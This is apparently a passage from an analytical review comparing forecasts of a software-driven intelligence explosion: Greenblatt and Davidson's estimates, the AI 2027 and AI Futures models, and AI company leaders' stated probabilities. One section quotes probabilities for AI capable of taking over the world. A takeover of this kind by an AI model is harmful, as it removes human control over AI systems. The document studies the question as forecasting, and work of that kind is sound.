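The 2.1 column uses Greenblatt's original guess, which puts his central case just below the threshold. He adopted the figure in the 4 column after Davidson's comment, but it is probably too high. Davidson was counting extra copies working in parallel, while Greenblatt's formula uses labour after a discount for parallel work. Two doublings of copies, discounted at 0.7, multiply labour by 2.6 instead of 4. The central case is then 1.26, which still favours acceleration, but by much less than 1.8.

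Another commenter reached a similar conclusion from "research taste", arguing that the best human researchers may learn about ten times as much from each experiment as those at the 90th percentile, despite having nearly the same brains and experience, so research taste could probably improve well beyond the human range. Greenblatt said this might raise his exponent from 1 to about 1.3, which would put the central case at 1.17, but he had no strong view on the size of the effect.

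### Davidson's estimate in the same thread

Davidson also posted his own estimate of r, which came to 1.2 after the same five adjustments that Forethought later published.

The last step lowers r from 1.7 as software nears its limits, and the size of that drop determines which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. Davidson first calculated a drop of 1.02 by 2030, at 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress, which would have left r at about 0.7. He then reduced the drop to "perhaps ~0.5", but the text has a placeholder where the reason should be. The smaller figure fits the rate he cited, one order of magnitude every two years, which allows for two or three by 2030. But that rate covers only improvements in the main training run. Including later improvements would bring software closer to its limits and make the drop larger.

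Greenblatt's version has the advantage of being based on language models, the technology in question. But he relied on his own judgment to estimate the rate of progress, whereas Epoch AI could measure it for computer vision from benchmarks and known training costs. He also doubted that r falls in a straight line. He thought, based on the history of semiconductors, that returns might hold up for longer and then drop sharply near the limit.

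Some of Davidson's other points would change Greenblatt's result by much more than the gap between it and 1. Companies' compute quadruples each year, but the experiments that matter most may have to grow along with the largest models. If so, the number of useful experiments hasn't increased, and labour produced all of the past progress. Setting compute growth to zero in Deep's formula raises the result from 0.90 to 2.7. On the other hand, compute could become more important as it gets scarce. Davidson wrote that if workers thought ten billion times faster, more labour would not help. If compute's weight rose from 0.4 to 0.7 during the explosion, the result would fall to 0.45.

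Davidson thought the compute issues, taken together, made an explosion somewhat less likely, but that the gains from smarter AI more than offset them.

They also disagreed about how much to discount work done in parallel. Davidson preferred an exponent of about 0.4. Greenblatt replied that this would make 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI no better than one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which he found implausible. He found 0.4 more plausible for smaller changes, such as going from 100 researchers to 1,000, and settled on about 0.55. By the end, he suspected they had been using the same symbol for different things.

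### Whether the number survived for good reasons

After Davidson's comments, Greenblatt wrote, "Maybe I'm now at like 60%". He had raised his estimate to account for smarter AI and lowered it somewhat because returns might fall as software approaches its limits.

There was a good reason for the increase. Greenblatt's appendix had left out the value of more capable researchers, an omission he described as conservative at the time, and Davidson's argument does not depend on the faulty formula. But the increase changed what the estimate depends on. Greenblatt originally argued that trends in language models already pointed towards acceleration. With the mistake corrected, those trends point slightly away from it unless smarter AI researchers are worth a good deal more than cheaper ones. The evidence that they are comes from the same small set of experiments and productivity studies that Forethought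 relies on.

A credence of 50 or 60 percent is reasonable for a result this close to the threshold, since modest changes to any of several guesses would move it to the other side. Such a credence mainly reflects the fact that the data can't tell the two outcomes apart. Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that estimates of r still fall on both sides of 1, for language models as well as for older fields. It also criticises measures of research input that count only labour and compute inside the companies, because academic research contributes too. Greenblatt's inputs also leave out academic research.

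Greenblatt's definition also requires a 500-fold gain, which a calculated r above 1 does not guarantee. Davidson said in the thread that by a software-only singularity he had meant only that r exceeds 1 at full automation, and that the explosion might not last long even then. In Forethought's later model, at the median distance to effective limits of 11 orders of magnitude, r must start at about 1.3 to stay above 1 throughout a 500-fold gain. Forethought's distribution puts the chance that r starts that high at about 45 percent, compared with 58 percent for r starting above 1. Software could also reach a 500-fold gain while progress slows, so 45 percent is not a direct estimate of the probability of Greenblatt's event.

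Greenblatt has continued to take the weaker outcome seriously. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said compute shortages might leave a fully automated AI company only two or three times as fast as it was with human staff, with diminishing returns soon after. He thought a speed-up of less than two times was fairly implausible. Later that year, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he wrote that a massive speed-up from automating AI research "isn't guaranteed" but seemed likely to him.

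### Davidson's changing credence

Davidson's estimate had changed before the thread. In earlier notes that one commenter quoted, he gave a 50 percent chance that efficiency gains alone would drive at least a temporary explosion. He raised this to about 85 percent when he included capability gains, with a central guess for r of about 3 and a plausible range from 0.5 to 6. He then lowered it to 65 percent after further considerations.

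The commenter had more recently heard that Davidson's estimate was about 25 percent, but wasn't sure this was still right. Someone else in the thread also had the impression that Davidson was about half as confident as Greenblatt, and wondered whether Davidson had a larger explosion in mind, which would explain much of the gap.

### Numbers for neighbouring events

The post by Greenblatt and Mallen also gives two higher probabilities, for developing AI powerful enough to have a serious chance of taking over the world before AI labour has pushed chip production more than tenfold above its trend. Greenblatt thought this was 75 percent likely to be feasible, and 60 percent likely to happen in practice, if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives before 2040. A software explosion is only one way to get there, so neither figure is an estimate of the loop. A single jump in research speed,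 buying up more of the existing chip supply, or a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could also be enough.

The sceptic whom Greenblatt was answering saw no reason for software to outpace hardware. The sceptic argued that AI had advanced by scaling up chips, spending and algorithms together, and that chip production had always grown the slowest, so past trends already reflected any limits from hardware. Greenblatt replied that the slow pace of building factories had not yet held AI back, because AI companies had increased their hardware spending three- or fourfold a year mainly by taking a larger share of what existing factories made. AI already accounted for about 20 percent of production at TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, and would need more than all of it by 2027 if the trend continued. This is a good answer to the claim about past trends, but it doesn't make the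 software loop any stronger. As the sceptic noted, it also implies that AI progress will slow down once the spare capacity runs out.

Davidson's 2023 takeoff framework gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20 percent of AI research to being able to automate all of it in under a year, and about a 30 percent chance that this would take under three years. A software explosion would begin at the end of that period.

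More recent forecasts start from "parity", the point at which a company would lose more by giving up its AI systems than by losing its human researchers. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated a median of about 1.75 years from parity to AI that beats top human experts at essentially all research that people can do remotely, if parity comes before 2035. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes for Planned Obsolescence, expected AI to reach "supremacy" in AI research within a year of parity. Supremacy is the point at which removing the humans would make research more productive. Both forecasts imply a large acceleration, but it need not come from software alone, because companies could keep adding chips during that time.

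## The forecasts of the AI 2027 authors

In the April 2025 takeoff supplement to AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland studied the same loop by estimating how many years human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next, and then how much AI would speed up that work. This method does not start from r. Their median estimate was about one year from an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to superintelligence, assuming no growth in computing power. By the end of 2025 they had replaced this method with a larger model, in which 38 percent of simulations meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

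### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The forecast starts by assuming that a company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. With 5 percent of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these AI coders as it has human researchers, and each one finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. People still choose most experiments. A "superhuman AI researcher" does the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers, so this milestone corresponds to full automation of AI research.

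A "superintelligent AI researcher" is better than the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. Superintelligence means having a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Research speed-up | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% range) | Simulated median time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
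| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | |

Take the first step. Four years of human research would take about ten months at 5 times the speed and two months at 25 times. The speed-up climbs exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, so the answer lies in between:

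4 × (1 − 5/25) / (5 × ln(25/5)) = 3.2 / 8.05 ≈ 0.40 years

That is nearly five months. The simulated median is a little lower because of the 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The same formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years for the other two steps, matching the published medians. The human research time grows about fivefold with each step, while the starting speed-up grows fivefold and then tenfold, so the last step, which would take people 95 years, takes the AI two months.

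The medians for the three steps add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole transition from superhuman coders to superintelligence is 13 months, ending in April 2028, because any one step could take decades. The 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that superhuman coders would "most likely" lead to superintelligence within a year, but a median of 13 months implies a chance slightly below half.

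### Where the inputs come from

The four years in the first step combine several possibilities. The coder might need only new training exercises (about two years of human work), or exercises that use far more compute (about five years). It might also lack something that takes a scientific advance to fix, such as the ability to learn from less data. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed five years for that case too, because researchers overcame many similar barriers in the decade before 2025.

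Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by assuming that people would have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matched the company's median researcher, and that matching the best would take another five. Total research would then have grown 1.5 times. The next gap is twice as large when measured in doublings, so total research has to grow 1.5 times twice over, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the result would be 60 years instead of 19, and the simulated step would last 11 months instead of less than four.

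They based the speed-up of 5 on a list of ways nearly free coding would save compute, such as concentrating chips on the most urgent project, running smaller experiments and catching bugs before a run starts. They multiplied the gains to get 5.8 and rounded down.

The estimate of a 25-fold speed-up starts from a thought experiment in which every researcher works 30 times as fast and so has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them working at 60 percent of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute, which gives a net speed-up of about 7. (Their formula gives 26 percent, or a speed-up of about 8.) They multiplied by 3 for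 having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share blind spots. A second method, based on the survey of five researchers that Forethought also used, gave 24.

They had even less evidence for abilities beyond the human range. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which better choice of experiments contributed 3.25. Applying the factor of 3.25 twice gives roughly 10, which turns 25 into 250. The final figure of 2,000 extends the same pattern.

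The simulation doesn't vary any of these speed-ups, so the published ranges reflect only uncertainty about human research time. Halving every speed-up would double the length of every step. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave longer medians, 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second. But they thought a long stall was much less likely. The top of their range for the second step was 2.1 years, compared with 56 years in the simulation.

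### A higher r than Forethought's

The calculation behind the 19 years also implies a value for r. A 50% increase in total research is 0.58 doublings, and Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it would raise the research speed-up about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland traced the disagreement to Davidson's allowance for smarter AI, which doubles an r based on efficiency gains. They thought doubling was too little, because an old algorithm might never match a newer one, however much compute it used. Similarly, they said, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without catching up with the best chess programs. That is a reasonable objection to measuring progress only by efficiency, but it doesn't show that the right value is 4.

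In August 2025, Forethought compared its forecast with that of AI 2027. By a rough calculation, Forethought's model implied about a 20 percent probability of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median. The forecasts' starting points differ. Forethought's is a fully automated workforce of copies of ordinary researchers, which Davidson and Houlden judged closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman researcher.

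### The story and the forecast

In the version of the scenario where the companies keep racing, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the supplement's median forecast. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the scenario's milestones, but that the team finished the forecast late, and making the story's takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. He said the supplement mostly explained their reasoning.

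The authors did not expect the scenario's events to happen in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when they began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Lifland told AXRP that nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. AI 2027 calls a takeoff of about one year "plausible".

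A detailed story also can't just follow the most likely event at each point. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A story that followed the most likely outcome each month would leave the event out, even though it has about an even chance of happening within two years. The team tried to get the broad course of events right and accepted that many of the details were improbable.

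### Criticism of the 2025 forecast

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind the companion forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. Titotal objected that the model had very little empirical validation and that its structure largely determined its answer. One version assumed that the length of task AI can handle first doubles in 4.5 months, and that each further doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Those times add up to 45 months, so task length reaches infinity in under four years whatever its starting value. When another reader lowered the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026.

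This criticism concerns the arrival date, which the takeoff forecast assumes. But the complaint about validation applies to the takeoff at least as strongly, because nobody has data on AI that does research better than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They defended the use of judgement and argued that a model restricted to well-measured quantities would leave out important factors. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the takeoff supplement, saying that it relied substantially on intuition because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". That is a fair defence of publishing a forecast, but it also means that the one-year median mainly reflects two people's judgement. They said it was closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

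Another criticism, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, addresses the takeoff itself. Amdahl's law says that tasks that are hard to automate limit how much research as a whole can speed up. For example, if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10 percent of researchers' time, research can't go more than 10 times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection in the supplement, replying that the limit holds only if researchers keep running the same experiments. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of all research time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, an AI that chose experiments five times as valuable would still make progress much more than twice as fast. The logic is sound, but the size of the speedup depends on how far AI can surpass people at choosing experiments. They thought there was room for at least a thousandfold improvement, reasoning that the best researchers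 are well ahead of the median and show no sign of approaching a ceiling.

There was also some confusion about the milestones. One participant was startled that Greenblatt took a superhuman AI researcher to be better than people at basically everything except vision. One of the forecast's authors replied that the milestone covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at AI research. That definition leaves no human task that can slow progress, but it makes the milestone harder to reach.

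### How the December 2025 model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both supplements with a single simulation. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which has to be able to replace a company's human coders but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, now defined as matching the best human's research taste. The three later milestones are the superintelligent AI researcher, AI that at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence.

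A reader who discussed the model with its authors summarised the equations in a comment on the forum version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The central ones are:

X = (α · C^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X

X is the rate at which a company completes experiments, C is compute for experiments, L is coding labour, T is research taste and S is the level of software. Both C and L already include a discount for work done in parallel. α sets the relative weight of C and L, and β has the same meaning as in the earlier models.

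The median for ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Since this is below 1, there is a limit to what extra coding labour can add. The authors were very unsure of this limit, with a 90 percent range of 2 to 201 times for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour.

Compute does not cap the gains from research taste in this way, because T multiplies X. An AI with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same experiments on the same chips. In the model, researchers at the 99.9th percentile have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI taste can keep rising with effective compute.

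To test whether the loop can sustain itself, the authors hold compute fixed after full automation and assume no further help from coding, so X stays constant. If taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles, T grows in proportion to S^m. The second equation then gives a software growth rate proportional to S^(m−β). Progress therefore accelerates only if m is greater than β, which the authors call a "taste-only singularity". This condition is equivalent to r > 1, where r = m/β.

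Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, which give an r of about 0.79. Each doubling of the research speed-up then takes

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the last. In the April 2025 forecast, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long. Most of the change comes from m, which the authors now based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

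### The probabilities, and which ones hold compute fixed

Only the first two rows of this table are probabilities of a software-only process. The others include growth in the company's computing power.

| Event | Model, with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view | Kokotajlo's own view | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After full automation, taste alone makes each doubling of the research speed-up faster than the last | 38% | | | Fixed |
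| The same, at least as steeply as in the April 2025 forecast | 17% | | | Fixed |
| Superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the April 2025 median | 38% | | | Grows |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% | | Grows |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence in under 3 years | 43% | 60% | | Grows |
| Median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | 5 years | 2 years | 1.5 years | Grows |

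The two 38 percent figures match by coincidence. The first is the closest equivalent to Forethought's 58 percent for r above 1, though it covers a narrower event. It excludes further gains from coding, which would raise it somewhat. It also excludes the limits of intelligence, which the authors think usually make little difference before superintelligence.

The 17 percent is close to Forethought's 20 percent for an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median. Both hold compute fixed, but they are only roughly comparable because the 17 percent measures how sharply progress accelerates and Forethought's figure measures how fast it goes. The 17 percent also covers every possible arrival date, whereas the 2025 forecast assumed a superhuman coder in 2027. Among simulations that reach that milestone in 2027, 35 percent accelerate more steeply than the 2025 forecast did. Early arrival and fast takeoff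 are correlated in the model because some of the same inputs affect both. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this link is real. He suspected that a later takeoff might be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

Hardware visibly affects the bottom four rows. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* found that changing an input meant only to set the date of the Automated Coder also lengthened the time from that date to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the model's developers guessed that a later takeoff is slower because compute is growing more slowly by then. To check, he delayed the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two ways, and the takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. He later noted that the pace of coding automation could also affect the takeoff's length.

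Lifland's adjustments make his figures even less like estimates of a software-only explosion. He raised the three-year figure from 43 to 60 percent mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In January 2026, AI Futures Project reported that he expected the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model's forecast but, for the same reason, expert-level AI about 1.5 years earlier. His one software-based argument was that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

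Kokotajlo sketched his own distribution by eye, starting from the model's output with his own inputs and shifting some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He called it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but trusted it less for the speed of takeoff than for the arrival date.

### Can taste keep improving?

The commenter who summarised the equations also questioned how the model treats taste far beyond the human range. If someone three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median taste, the model's rule gives someone nine standard deviations above it about 50 times (3.7³). The commenter had no idea whether that was right. The reply was that the full model includes limits that slow the growth, and that a survey of 12 people suggested the rule holds roughly within the human range. But most of an intelligence explosion would happen beyond that range.

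Another commenter argued that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments, rather than having it as a general ability, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. On this view, AI could get a head start from textbooks and expert interviews but would then need a steady supply of new results. This is a serious problem for the taste-only condition, which holds the rate of experiments constant while taste keeps improving. If taste depends on new experiments, a shortage of compute would slow its growth too, and 38 percent would be too high unless AI learned to get much more from each result.

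The authors have since revised the model several times, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a new way of setting the date of the Automated Coder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speeds within a year, and that how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than the input values.

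## Probabilities stated by AI company staff

The clearest probabilities from AI company staff are for automation. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In February 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gave roughly even odds that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Neither gave a probability that AI progress would then keep accelerating.

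### Clark's 60 percent

Clark describes the event in two ways. Early in his essay, it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end, it is a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that can train its successor by itself. He did not expect this in 2026 and put the probability for 2027 at 30 percent. He thought this might happen first with a weaker model, as a proof of concept, because frontier models cost far more and take many more people to build.

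Together the two numbers imply a 43 percent chance that AI research is automated in 2028 if it has not been by the end of 2027 (0.3 / 0.7). Clark wrote that if 2028 ends without automated research, an outcome he gives a 40 percent chance, current methods must have some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. His 60 percent is therefore largely the probability that current methods are good enough.

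His evidence is public, and much of it consists of test results:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench: fixing real software problems | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench: reproducing the results of published papers | about 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench: entering machine learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
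| METR: length of task that AI completes half the time | about 30 seconds (2022) | about 12 hours (2026) |

Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the trend across all of them. He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he is less sure about research. PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems can improve small models through further training. The best systems scored 25 to 28 percent in April 2026, compared with 51 percent for the versions that company researchers made. Clark limited his 2027 estimate to 30 percent because he thinks research needs some creativity, and he had seen only early signs of creativity in AI, mostly in mathematics and computer science.

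He thinks fairly uncreative systems could still build a successor because researchers mostly take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. AI could take over that routine without having an original idea.

This argument supports automation much better than a software explosion. The routine Clark describes depends on ever larger computers, while a software explosion would have to rely on efficiency gains. Clark credits the large efficiency gains of the past to rare inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and he doubts that AI can yet produce such ideas. AI can already make smaller gains, such as writing faster low-level code for chips.

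Clark's forecast also doesn't specify how good the successor must be or how quickly it must be built. A model that took as long as the human staff to make an equally modest improvement would still count. Clark treats an intelligence explosion as a separate idea. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls autonomous self-improvement "more likely than not" by the end of 2028, then describes an intelligence explosion as AI suddenly improving at blinding speed.

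### Amodei's even odds and soft takeoff

Amodei's threshold is higher than Clark's. He uses "country of geniuses" to mean millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, inferred that such AI could do all or virtually all AI research without human help.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90 percent confident of reaching this level within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and the other half to the possibility that AI never masters work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. For one to three years he had only a "hunch", "more like a 50/50 thing". Later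 in the conversation he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%", so small differences between these spoken impressions mean little.

Amodei was more restrained about speed. Patel asked him why no company had pulled away from the others if AI was helping to build better AI. Amodei guessed that coding models made Anthropic's overall progress 15 to 20 percent faster, up from about 5 percent six months earlier, and he expected that figure to keep snowballing. He called this a "soft takeoff" that follows smooth but fairly steep exponentials. He also mocked the idea that self-improving AI would almost immediately be building structures around the sun.

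The growing speed-up Amodei described is consistent with a feedback loop. But he also expected the industry to roughly triple its computing capacity each year, and he did not separate out how much of the progress software could sustain alone. His estimate and Clark's are broadly compatible on when automation might arrive.

### Forecasts without a probability, and targets

In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House science office its official forecast that "powerful AI", its term for the country of geniuses, would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt could not tell what probability this implied. Some of the company's wording suggested more than 50 percent and some only a substantial chance, so he assumed about 50 percent. His own estimate was 6 percent. He proposed declaring the forecast wrong if AI was clearly not that capable by July 2027, and noted that many Anthropic employees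 may not share the company's view.

In June 2026, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro ranked three futures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They did not think AI progress was likely to stall. They thought the company was "likely heading into" a future where AI does most of the work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. They called full self-improvement "plausible", which sounds weaker than the 60 percent Clark had published a month earlier. The two statements can be reconciled, because the second future could lead into the third and the ranking has no dates.

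The June essay also says that the pace of full self-improvement would depend on how much compute was available, or on how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently. Only the case in which efficiency gains set the pace would be a software explosion.

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). These dates can't be turned into probabilities, because a company can set a target that it expects to miss or one it thinks it has a 90 percent chance of meeting.

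OpenAI's targets also require less than the event Clark describes. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an "intern" carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI declared that goal met in September 2026, by its own measurements. The automated researcher, now due by March 2028, is to work "under human supervision", so OpenAI could meet that target with people still taking part in the research. The company also says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough, which could delay the target for reasons other than AI capability.

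OpenAI's chief scientist has gone further than the company's targets. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He gives no percentage, and his judgement is about what could happen if development continues on its current path. He hopes that companies will voluntarily slow down. Like Clark, he ties progress to hardware. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger computers, so it is hard to read his expectation as a forecast of acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

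Google DeepMind's position is the least specific of the three. Clark calls it the "most circumspect", citing only a statement that alignment research (making AI pursue the goals people intend) should be automated "when feasible".

| Source | Date | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its successor alone: 30% for 2027, 60% or more by the end of 2028 | Probability of automation |
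| Amodei, to Patel | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses": about 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | Probability of a level of ability |
| Anthropic, official forecast | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Expectation, no probability |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Full self-improvement is "plausible" | Verbal judgement, no date |
| Pachocki | September 2026 | "Strong expectation" that progress could be sustained into self-improvement | Verbal judgement, no date |
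| OpenAI | Announced October 2025 | Research intern by September 2026, automated researcher by March 2028 | Targets |

### Interviews with 25 researchers

These statements come from executives and senior scientists. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is the fullest source for the views of other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

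Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought the change would be gradual and was already under way.

Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute, which came up in 11. Fifteen researchers distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

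None of this gives a probability, because the interviewers didn't ask for one. They asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and whether they were sceptical of any part of it. Their definition also combined improvement that comes "faster and better than the last time" with "exponential growth", which is different. Exponential growth needs an r of only 1, so two people could both accept the definition while disagreeing about whether each improvement would come faster than the last.

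The sample can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on the subject, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They tried to include dissenters, but people who don't take the subject seriously had little reason to spend an hour on it. Only seven participants were current company researchers, so one different answer would move that group's result by 14 percentage points. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions for the charts comparing companies with universities.

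The interviews are better evidence about why the two groups differ. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. One academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants pointed out that believers leave universities to join the companies, so agreement inside a company partly reflects who chose to work there. Sceptics added that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate.

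### How much weight insiders deserve

Anthropic has a clear commercial motive for warning that AI may soon improve itself, because the warning also advertises how good its AI is. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its June essay. Axios had called its earlier announcement on the subject partly a "positioning play", since Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible AI company.

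But salesmanship alone does not explain these statements well, because the same people have asked for things that could cost their companies money. Anthropic says it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

Spending is another clue to what executives believe. Amodei told Patel that he would not buy $1 trillion of computing power a year for 2027, because Anthropic could go bankrupt if its revenue grew even one year later than planned. He was mainly unsure how quickly customers would pay for powerful AI, but he also said the technology might come in 2028 instead of 2027. A company that was nearly certain would take a bigger risk, so the purchases are more consistent with his even odds than with the confident tone of the official forecast.

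Amodei also made a simpler prediction, which was right about the direction but too early by the stricter of two measures. In early 2025 he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened by the deadline. Amodei later said it had, at Anthropic and some other places, and called it "a very weak criterion". In May 2026, eight months after the deadline, Anthropic put Claude's share of the code it merged into its main codebase at over 80 percent. Its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more also counted scripts and experiments.

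Outsiders, by contrast, have underestimated progress. In late 2025, Greenblatt extended METR's trend and forecast that AI would be able to complete tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April, could already complete tasks at least that long. Even so, by September progress appeared to be behind the official forecast. Greenblatt had estimated that, to stay on schedule, AI would by then have to complete most engineering tasks that take people many months. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months.

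Insiders' main advantage is access to evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic, for example, used records of its researchers' work to test the skill that Clark thought was missing. It picked 129 moments where a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. This is useful evidence on whether AI is acquiring research judgement, though Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to judge the results.

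Private evidence of this kind, like most of the speed-ups companies measure, is mainly evidence about when AI will be able to do the research. It is weaker evidence about r and compute limits, so insiders' estimates deserve more weight on when research will be automated than on the chance of an explosion.

Clark and Pachocki both co-wrote a more cautious assessment of that chance, the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which calls a software-driven explosion possible but gives no probability. It recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report data that would help settle the question, including how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Much of that data exists only inside the companies, including the two that employ Clark and Pachocki.

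## The low estimates from Epoch AI researchers

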